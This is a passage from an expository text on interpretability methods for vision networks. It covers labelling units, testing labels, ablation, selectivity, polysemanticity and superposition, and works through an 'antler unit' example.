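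The last term favours specific descriptions. People's descriptions are often accurate but too general, such as "text" for an AlexNet unit that responds specifically to text on screens. Suppose that for nine stags, the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.3 and "antlers" 0.2, but people use "animals" for 10% of units and "antlers" for 0.1%. The scores are then −0.74 for "animals" and −0.23 for "antlers", so "antlers" is chosen even though the captioning model gives it a lower probability.

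Hernandez and colleagues evaluated MILAN by measuring how similar its descriptions were in meaning to human descriptions. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38, compared with 0.34 for the captioning model without the last term and 0.24 for Network Dissection. This is evidence that MILAN can partly replace human annotators, but not that the annotators were right, because they saw only the same 15 images as MILAN. MILAN also makes its own mistakes, such as leaving cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

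### Matching images to words

Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* labels units using CLIP, which can score how well any text fits any image. The method doesn't need human descriptions of units.

1. Use CLIP to score every image against every word in a long list.
2. Record the unit's average activation for each image.
3. Choose the word that best fits the unit's 100 most activating images, with a penalty for words that also fit the layer's other units.

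In step 3, each image adds log(1 + q(p − 1)) to a word's score, where p is the probability CLIP gives the word for that image, and q falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. If q were 1, the term would be log p, and a single image with p close to zero could make the word's score very low. With q at 0.97, an image can't lower the score by more than 3.5. "Antler" could therefore get the highest score even if a few of the 100 images had no antlers.

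Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the class units of a ResNet-50, whose correct labels are known. With the 1,000 class names as candidate labels, it labeled 95% of the units correctly. A simpler version that compared activations with CLIP scores across all the images labeled only 16% correctly. Labels for hidden units are less reliable. In a check of 500 randomly chosen units, the description was a good match for 65.5%.

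CLIP-Dissect can sometimes label a unit correctly even when none of its images show the concept. Using a collection without any dogs, it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units, so it could also label a unit "antler" without any pictures of antlers. But it doesn't use information about where in the image the unit is active. If the top 100 images all show stags in woodland, it has little basis for choosing between "antler", "deer" and "forest".

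*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) describes INVERT, which uses photographs labeled with what they show but doesn't need outlines. It ranks concepts by AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Suppose three antler images have activations of 9, 6 and 2, and four other images have 7, 1, 1 and 0. There are 12 ways to pair an antler image with one of the others, and the antler image has the higher activation in 10 of them, so the AUC is 0.83. A unit whose activation was unrelated to antlers would have an AUC of about 0.5. INVERT can also build combinations such as "antelope or elk" by adding one concept at a time and keeping the best combinations at each length.

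### Proposing, drawing and revising

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT each produce a label without testing it on new images. LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, includes this testing in its search for a label.

1. Rank ImageNet's 1,000 class names by how strongly photographs of each class activate the unit. Put the top five and five random others on a list.
2. Show the list and its scores to a language model, which proposes a new label.
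3. Have an image generator make five pictures of the proposed label.
4. Add the label to the list, with the unit's average activation on those pictures as its score.
5. After ten rounds, ask the language model for a label that summarises the top three, and score it in the same way. The label with the highest score wins.

For unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the list started with "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model first proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and then "weightlifting", which had the highest score, 1.46. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that the search stayed within the gym theme and did not cover other things the unit might respond to.

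The starting list matters a lot, because the language model supplies the winning label for only 25% of units on average, and the rest keep an ImageNet class name. For an antler unit, the list would probably start with horned animals such as ibex and impala, and the language model would have to propose "antlers" based on those names.

### Describing a feature without photographs

All these methods depend on photographs or generated pictures, which usually show more than one thing. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a blank white image to a model that combines an image encoder with a language model. The method adds a feature's direction to the encoder's activations at every position, a technique called steering, and asks the language model what the image shows.

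The features come from sparse autoencoders, but the same procedure should work for a single unit of such an encoder. It would not work directly on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has no language model to describe what it detects.

Steering alone gives weaker descriptions than showing the language model a feature's top five images. For the Gemma 3 model, pictures generated from the steering descriptions activated the feature more than random photographs did 67.5% of the time. The figure was 79.1% for descriptions based on the top images with heatmaps of the active regions, and 83.8% for descriptions that combined the two methods.

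But steering helps with one common error. The team looked at the 300 features where the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active regions. In many cases, steering correctly described a background, while the description from the top images named an animal in front of it. For one feature, the top images produced the description "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with small dark berries. With heatmaps, over 40% of the descriptions from top images made this mistake. When the researchers blacked out the inactive regions instead, fewer than 8% did. These percentages apply only to the 300 selected features, so the error is presumably rarer overall.

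A unit that responds to bare branches could get the label "stag" in the same way if its top images include stags. Blacking out the inactive regions is an easy precaution that also works for ordinary classifiers.

### Testing a label on new images

The simplest check is to collect new images of the proposed concept and see whether they activate the unit. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) made this check into a benchmark, *CoSy*, which works in three steps.

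1. Have an image generator make pictures of the label.
2. Record the unit's activations on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations, either by AUC or by the difference between their averages, divided by the standard deviation of the control set.

Because the pictures are generated, *CoSy* can test any label, including ones like "antler" that are missing from the usual datasets.

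This test produced the scores for unit 255 of DINOv3, which had the rival labels "elk", "antelope" and "longhorned vehicle". LINE's "longhorned vehicle" scored highest, with an AUC of 0.95. Even at that high score, an average of 5% of the control photographs, or 2,500 in a set of 50,000, activate the unit more than a generated picture does.

The activations are also low, so "longhorned vehicle" may only be the best of several poor labels. Pictures of a "longhorned vehicle" average 0.85, "canoe" 0.80 and LINE's summary label, "vehicle", 0.54, while the top 1% of photographs all exceed 1.03. By contrast, pictures for a ResNet-50 unit that LINE labels "geyser" average 3.77, far above that unit's top-1% level of 2.23.

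Researchers can also search for new images instead of generating them. Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues label units using concept induction, which searches a hierarchy of classes for a description that fits the images that activate a unit and excludes those that don't. They then download new images using the label as a search keyword, and test statistically whether these activate the unit more than images found with other keywords.

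A significant result rules out chance, but the label may still be poor. The Mann–Whitney test, a common choice for this kind of comparison, depends only on the AUC and the number of images. With 200 images in each group, an AUC of only 0.56 is significant at the 5% level. Searching for "antlers" would also return many images of whole deer, so a unit that responds to deer could easily pass with the label "antlers".

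### Two plausible labels for one unit

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter threshold. The method first keeps only units whose strong activations stand out, meaning that the 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times the median activation. It crops each remaining unit's top 20 images to the most active region, groups similar crops, and uses CLIP to choose two labels for each group. An image generator then makes pictures of each label. The label's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

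For unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, this produced two labels, and someone looking only at the top images could reasonably have chosen either one. "Small round whiskers" had an activation rate of 0.26 and "curly dense hair" had 0.98.

About 1% of ordinary photographs pass the threshold, so even 0.26 is far above chance. Perhaps some of the whiskered animals in the generated pictures also had curly coats. This is a reason to compare rival labels with each other as well as with random photographs.

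Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86% for their labels on a ResNet-50, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gap comes from their verification step, which discards every label that scores below the initial average and so necessarily raises the average of the rest. Without that step, their average is 73%. This is a fairer comparison, although it still leaves out the units that the method discarded at the start.

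The activation rate measures recall on generated pictures, so a high rate for one label doesn't rule out others. If a unit responds to all forked shapes, "antlers" and "bare branches" could both have an activation rate of 0.98. A label is good only if its rate is high and the rates for similar concepts are low.

Editing real photographs is another way to separate a concept from its surroundings. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another brought the matching units' activations close to zero. The edits need checking by eye, because the model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed something else, and a change in image resolution alone could lower the activation.

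### Scores that favour the wrong label

Even with good test images, some scores can't distinguish a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this by deleting half of a concept's labels or doubling their number with random additions. AUC, as used by INVERT and *CoSy*, failed the deletion test because it fell noticeably for only 53% of the real units tested, compared with 99% for correlation.

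The earlier example illustrates the reason. The unit fires for 90 of 100 antler images, all 450 images of horned animals and nothing else in a set of 50,000. Suppose it fires equally strongly for all these images. The correct label is "horns or antlers".

| Label | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Horns | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Horns or antlers | 0.991 | 0.99 |

AUC is higher for the label "horns", although the unit also fires for nearly all the antlers. Under that label, the 90 antler images that activate the unit count as mistakes, but they are a tiny share of the 49,550 images without horns. Under the correct label, the ten antler images that the unit misses are a larger share of the 550 images that should activate it. F1 is higher for the correct label because it compares the 90 mistakes with the unit's 540 firings instead.

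A different set of measures often fails to detect labels that are too broad. One is people's ratings of how well a label fits a unit's top images. Another is a correlation calculated from a sample of half highly activating images and half random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to 100 antler images out of 50,000, and a broader label also covers 100 other images. The 25 random images have only about a 5% chance of including any of the extra ones, so the correct label and the broader one usually get the same score. When the researchers added wrong labels, the correlation fell for only 60% of units with this sampling, compared with almost all units with ordinary sampling.

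Plain accuracy fails both tests because most images neither show the concept nor activate the unit, and these images dominate the score. Cosine similarity passes both tests but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, so passing does not guarantee that a measure is reliable.

Tests that use generated pictures also have the missing-labels problem, because the researcher knows that the generated pictures show the labelled concept but not which of the control photographs do. If a unit responds to all antlers and its label is "moose", generated moose will activate it strongly, and the few deer in the control set will barely affect the score. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that these tests are biased towards labels that are too specific and shouldn't be the only evidence.

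Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither of *CoSy*'s scores passes both tests, so they also report the correlation between a unit's activations and how well its label fits every photograph in a dataset. They measure the fit with a model similar to CLIP. The table gives averages over six networks. Describe-and-Dissect captions crops of a unit's top images and has a language model summarise the captions. A bug affected its results on the two vision transformers.

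| Method | *CoSy* AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting list only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE comes first on both measures, but the size of its lead differs greatly between them. Its rounds of revision raise its AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but hardly change its correlation. Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC but nearly matches LINE on correlation, and beats it on both networks trained on scenes. Part of LINE's advantage on *CoSy* may come from using the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, its AUC was 0.93 and its correlation was almost unchanged.

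All the correlations are very low. This may be partly because the scoring model's scores also vary among the many photographs that don't show the concept. A single label also seems to leave out much of what many units respond to. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's top three labels into one description, the average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, while the AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

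## Does the network use the unit as if it meant the concept?

Even if a unit passes every test so far, firing for nearly all antlers and almost nothing else, the later layers might not use its output. To check, researchers change the unit, for example by ablating it, and see whether the network's classifications change. When Zaigrajew and colleagues edited a volcano out of a photograph, they were testing what makes a unit fire, not how the unit affects the network's output.

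### Switching a unit off

To ablate a convolutional unit, researchers set its whole activation map to zero and rerun every test image without retraining the network. The drop in accuracy is a measure of the unit's importance.

Ablation can fix a unit at zero or at its average value. Morcos and colleagues tried both and used zero because average values did more damage in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Zero also suits an antler unit, which should already be at zero for most photographs. Ablation doesn't change the network's output on those photographs, so any damage must come from images that activate the unit.

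A unit can track a concept closely even if the rest of the network barely uses the unit's output. For example, if an antler unit reaches 10 for stags but the next layer multiplies it by 0.001, it contributes only 0.01. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports that certain units tracked speckle, a grainy kind of image corruption, but restoring those units did not improve the model's reconstruction of the images.

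A unit can even work against the class it tracks. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that, in the deeper half of a vision transformer, ablating activation patterns associated with certain classes hurt performance on other classes more than on those classes. This may be because the patterns act like inhibitory neurons in the brain, which can carry information about a feature while suppressing it.

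### Average accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They ablated units one at a time in three networks and compared the damage with the unit's class-conditional mean selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, highly selective units were no more important than others.

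They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. But they measured selectivity for classes, and they acknowledge that the result may not extend to features, which would include antlers. They also measured damage across all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a single class.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, unit 115 of the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

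Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The classes most affected can also help to check a unit's label. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, ablating a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background did the most damage to "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". These classes have little in common apart from their lettering, which supports the label.

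With so many classes, at least one will probably look damaged by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues ablated random mixtures of units and found that the worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they ablated a single unit.

They also confirmed the earlier finding that removing a more selective unit reduces overall accuracy less, but found that it reduces accuracy more for the worst-affected class. A simple classifier using only a unit's IoU scores correctly predicted this class for 38.7% of units in networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

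The total size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found that two ResNets that lost the 10% of units with the largest weights stayed near chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 even after 20 rounds of retraining, but recovered from losing any other tenth of the weight range. An antler unit with very small weights is therefore less likely to matter, however well its label fits.

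### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment on the 512 units of conv5_3 in the VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each scene class, they ablated each unit separately and ranked the units by how much accuracy the class lost on the training images. Network Dissection had matched the four most important units for "ski resort" to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team then ablated groups of units and measured the loss of accuracy on new photographs.

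Single-class accuracy is balanced accuracy, so chance is 50%. A network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50%, because it would get every ski resort wrong and every other image right.

| Units left in conv5_3 | Ski resort accuracy (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
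| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four of the 512 units eliminates more than half of the network's advantage over chance in recognizing ski resorts, and removing 20 eliminates nearly all of it. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it recognized about 63% of ski resorts with all its units, 28% without the four and 7% without the 20. That 56-point loss lowers the average over all classes by only 0.15 points. The average fell by 0.7 points, so most of the drop came from other scenes that also rely on these units.

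With only the 20 units left, the network can barely classify other scenes but still recognizes ski resorts well. The other classes show the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered average accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This shows that the network relies on a few units for each class, but it doesn't prove that their labels are right. If the snow unit contributes information about snow, ablating it should also reduce accuracy on other snowy scenes, but only slightly on ski resorts photographed in summer. Bau and colleagues offer some indirect support for the labels. Units important to many classes had higher IoU scores than units important to one class or none, as we would expect if many scenes share building blocks such as snow and trees.

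They also altered a ski resort photograph imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active, though the photograph showed none of these. The bed unit's activity apparently favors the bedroom classification even when there is no bed. A unit can therefore play the role of a concept in classification even on images where it fails to track that concept.

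### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network whose training assumed that the unit would be there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

A negative α lowers selectivity and a positive α raises it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to normal at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell further when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong increase cut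 the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%.

The networks might have kept the same selectivity but moved it into mixtures of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixture in each layer and found that its selectivity had generally fallen too. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where an antler unit would be most likely.

The penalty would also discourage units for parts that several classes share. Suppose a unit averages 10 for each of ImageNet's nine horned classes and 0 for the other 991. Its average over all classes except the top one is 0.08, so its selectivity is (10 − 0.08)/(10 + 0.08), or about 0.98. However, a network whose average selectivity is 0.22 could still contain a few very selective units. Even if networks can learn to work without such units, a normally trained network may still rely on the ones it has.

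Selective units often matter so little that their existence needs explaining. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) suggests that many are left over from the start of training. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next few passes in all but the last group of layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start hurt accuracy, while suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

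Ablating the most selective units in the early and middle layers did less damage than ablating random ones at every stage of training, but in the last group of layers it did more. A candidate antler unit near the output is therefore more likely to matter than an equally selective one halfway through the network.

### Most of the effect comes from ordinary images

A unit's label usually comes from its most activating images, but these may account for little of what the unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) ablated each unit of a ResNet-50 and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share came from the unit's most activating images.

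| Most activating images | Share of all images | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 15 images has about nine times the effect of an average image, but the 15 together account for only 0.26% of the total effect. MILAN's 15 images and CLIP-Dissect's 100 therefore each leave out more than 98% of an average unit's effect.

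Unit 136 in the last group of layers activates most strongly for snow and skiing, but it also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals. Labels based on its top images miss this weaker response.

The totals may exaggerate how much the lower activations matter. They count helpful and harmful changes alike, so thousands of tiny shifts with no particular meaning could add up to a large share. But they do suggest a way to test whether a unit responds only to antlers. If the unit is at zero on every image without antlers, ablating it changes nothing on those images. If 1% of the images show antlers, the top 1% would then account for all of the unit's effect. The average unit in the last group of layers gets only 13.6% of its effect from its top 2% of images.

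Oikarinen and Weng propose describing units with several concepts instead of one. A linear explanation is a weighted sum, such as

activation ≈ 12 × P(antler) + 5 × P(branches)

where P is the probability that the image shows the concept. A photograph with a 0.9 probability of antlers and 0.4 of branches would have a predicted activation of 10.8 + 2 = 12.8. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates the probabilities. A program then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would barely improve the predictions. It fits the weights to images from the unit's whole activation range.

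They scored these explanations by the correlation between predicted and real activations on new images. They also computed an ablation score by replacing the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the network's loss changed. A score of 1 means the replacement did not change the loss, and 0 means it was no better than fixing the unit at its average activation.

| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
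|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation with SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |

Linear explanations do much better than single labels, but they still avoid only about 7% of the disruption caused by fixing a unit's activation at its average. Better explanations and better estimates of the probabilities would help, but Oikarinen and Weng believe much of the problem is that many units have no simple description. An "antler" label could therefore be correct but miss most of what the network gets from the unit.

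### Small effects and shared concepts

Freiesleben finds the ablation results of Zhou and colleagues unconvincing. Freiesleben reads them as showing that removing a unit reduces a class's performance by about 8% on average, and that the 50-point loss for waterfalls is an extreme case. Freiesleben also expects that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes.

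That prediction is untested, and experiments on groups of units suggest that it may be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. The 20 ski resort units are an even clearer example.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed much larger groups of units from an AlexNet trained without labels. They set all the face-selective units to zero, then did the same for units selective for bodies, scenes and written words. Removing each group impaired recognition of a different set of ImageNet classes, and the correlation between the damage from any two groups averaged only 0.02. But in one layer, more than a third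 of the units belonged to one of the four groups. These experiments are good evidence that groups of units have specific roles, which is compatible with Freiesleben's main claim that single units do not represent concepts.

The argument from small effects is weaker, because a class is not the same as a concept. A network can also recognize a bedroom by its wardrobe and curtains, so removing even a perfect bed unit should only partly reduce its accuracy on bedrooms. Freiesleben's own definition concerns the role of the concept, which here means whether a visible bed still makes the network more likely to classify the image as a bedroom after the ablation. A drop in class accuracy doesn't measure this directly.

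Image generators allow a more direct test, because their output shows the concept itself. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This is strong evidence that the units help to produce trees, although it took 20 of them to remove about half of the tree pixels.

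Redundancy could also explain small effects. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating single units with clear meanings in a language model barely changed its predictions, because training had spread each feature over many units. It recommends ablating a direction instead, which removes the feature from all of them at once. If the antler feature is also spread over many units, the network may depend on it without needing any particular antler unit.

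### What an antler unit should and should not break

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that a selective unit is weak evidence about what a network does. A strong hypothesis would predict that ablating units hurts accuracy on images containing their feature, such as images of round objects for the curve detectors, and that ablating more selective units hurts it more. If the network relies more on a distributed code, ablating the right mixture of units should hurt accuracy more than ablating any single unit.

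For antlers, this requires a classifier with a class that antlers help to identify, such as "elk". Suppose it has 1,000 classes and 200 test photographs of elk, half of them with antlers, and gets 80% right in each half. After the ablation, accuracy falls to 50% on the photographs with antlers and stays at 80% on the rest. This lowers accuracy on elk by 15 points, but average accuracy over all classes by only 0.015 points. If accuracy had instead fallen to 65% in both halves, the drop for elk would be the same, but the unit would seem to help with elk in general. The comparison would be cleaner with photographs that differ only in whether the animal has antlers.

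Ablating the unit should also leave the network as good as before at recognizing ibex and impala. If it gets worse, the network probably uses the unit for horns too. Worse recognition of forest scenes would suggest that it uses the unit for branches or woodland. The new mistakes should also be consistent with losing antlers, so the network should be more likely to mistake an elk for a horse than for an unrelated object such as a teapot.

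Ablating other units might do similar damage, so the test needs controls. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of audio-language models, compared each group of ablated units with 20 random groups of the same size from the same layers. For the groups with the largest effects, it also used control groups matched for how often and how strongly their units were active. For an antler unit, the matched controls matter more than the random ones, because most randomly chosen units would be active on far more photographs.

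Researchers could also run the test in reverse by forcing the unit to a high value over the head of an elk without antlers. If the network uses the unit as evidence of antlers, the score for "elk" should rise.

If ablating the unit does no damage, the next step is to ablate it together with other candidates. If removing either of two antler units lowers accuracy on antlered elk by 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 30, the network depends on antlers. Each unit can largely replace the other, so neither is "the antler unit". If removing all the candidates together still does no damage, "antler" may describe what these units respond to, but there is no evidence that the network uses them to recognize elk.

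## Why do many units respond to unrelated things?

If ablating a candidate antler unit made a network worse at recognizing both elk and violins, the unit would appear to have two unrelated functions, as many real units do. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images for the unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature that people might have overlooked.

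*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes three such units in a layer near the end of Inception V3, a later version of the same network. One unit's top images show apples and sports scenes, another unit responds to peacocks and vans, and a third responds to toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Most of the units analysed in that layer were polysemantic to some degree. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) gives further examples, including a unit for mountains and highways and one for dining rooms and fire escapes.

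Whether two things are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) distinguish polysemantic units from faceted ones, which respond to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, but they admit that the distinction is subjective. A unit for moose, reindeer and stags would be faceted and could be labelled "antler", while a unit for antlers and violins would be polysemantic. A unit for antlers and leafless branches could be either, depending on whether one considers "forked shape" a real concept.

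Some units do have a single meaning. According to *Curve Detectors*, the ten curve units in InceptionV1 are not polysemantic. They respond weakly to edges and angles, but that follows from how they detect curves.

### Are units better than random mixtures?

If many units respond to unrelated things, single units may be the wrong variables to label. Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that random combinations of units were as meaningful as single units, because the images that most activated a random combination also seemed to have something in common.

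In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested this claim with Network Dissection. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and replaced them with 256 random mixtures. If f is the list of the 256 activations at one position, the new variables are

r = Qf

where Q is a random rotation, a grid of 256 by 256 weights. Each row of Q has length 1 and is at right angles to every other row. A rotation loses no information, because applying the reverse rotation Qᵀ to r gives back f. If the next layer multiplies f by weights W, a layer with weights WQᵀ does exactly the same job on the rotated values:

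(WQᵀ)(Qf) = Wf

With only two units, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

r₂ = −0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

Suppose the first unit detects antlers and the second detects keyboards. An antler photograph with activations (10, 0) becomes (r₁, r₂) = (7.1, −7.1), and a keyboard photograph with activations (0, 10) becomes (7.1, 7.1). The new variable r₁ is 7.1 for both, so it looks polysemantic. But the next layer can still recover the antler unit by computing 0.71r₁ − 0.71r₂, which is 10 for the antlers and 0 for the keyboard.

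After the random rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer concepts. With partial rotations, the drop grew with the size of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated values. Retraining the top layers of a scene classifier raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

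These results may be compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for the best mixture after the rotation looked highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best unit's. Someone who looked only at the top images could easily have judged the mixture as good as a unit.

The experiment shows that units match the concepts in Broden better than random mixtures of units do, but not that they match them better than every mixture. People who believe in distributed codes don't expect concepts to lie in random directions. In a random mixture of 256 units, each unit's weight is typically about 1/16, so a concept that the network represents with one unit, or with a particular mixture of two or three, would nearly disappear among the others.

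Changes in training can also affect how well units match concepts. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training to a common average and spread. This version was slightly more accurate than the standard one (50.5% against about 50.0%), but its units matched considerably fewer concepts. The researchers suspect that putting all the units on the same scale makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's axes. However, ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation throughout and still matched the most concepts, although it also has more units.

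Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has an antler unit, and researchers have to check each network separately, even when two networks have the same design.

### Choosing the mixtures by how much they vary

Principal component analysis is a standard way to choose non-random mixtures of units. It finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most across images, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If two units always have equal activations, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), one component with weights (0.71, 0.71) captures all the variation, while each unit captures half.

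*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared principal components with units in AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, the first 42 components account for 80% of the variation, while it takes 2,782 units to account for the same share.

Dey and colleagues also ran a study with 22 people. For each component or unit, participants saw two visualisations of images arranged along it, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and were asked to pick the one that showed a coherent transition. On average, they chose correctly more often for components than for units in every layer. In most layers, removing the components with the most variation reduced AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the units with the most variation. Dey and colleagues conclude that units are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet.

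Principal components capture as much variation as possible by definition, so units could not have done better in the comparison of 42 with 2,782. The gap shows that the activations of AlexNet's units are strongly correlated, but it doesn't show that the components mean anything. The user study is better evidence, but it only tests whether people can see an order in the images, not whether they can name what changes.

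Principal components also seem poorly suited to rare concepts. Suppose antlers appear in 1% of images and raise the activation along some direction from 0 to 10. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10², or about 1. If the activation along another direction rises by the same amount for half of all images, perhaps those taken outdoors, the variance is 25. The first few dozen components would mostly describe common differences like this, so a researcher who studied only those could miss antlers.

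### Five features in two units

According to the superposition hypothesis, units respond to unrelated things because a network represents more features than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to reconstruct artificial features after passing them through a layer with fewer units than features. When the features were rare enough, a network with two units could store five of them by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. One unit's response to a feature is then the cosine of that feature's angle, and the other's is the sine.

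| Feature | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antlers | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Teapot | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Canoe | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Keyboard | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Violin | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer can detect antlers by multiplying the two activations by the weights in the antler row and adding the results. The sum is 1.00 for antlers, 0.31 for a teapot or a violin, and −0.81 for a canoe or a keyboard. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves 0.69 for antlers and zero for the other four. The same procedure works for every row, so the network can recover all five features from two units.

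Superposition fails when features appear together. A photograph of a stag beside a canoe produces activations of 0.19 and 0.59, the sums of the antler and canoe rows. Reading out the teapot row gives 0.62, while the antler and canoe rows give only 0.19 each. After the subtraction, only the teapot is left, though the photograph doesn't contain one. Superposition is therefore useful only if such combinations are rare enough that the occasional mistake does less harm than giving up some features.

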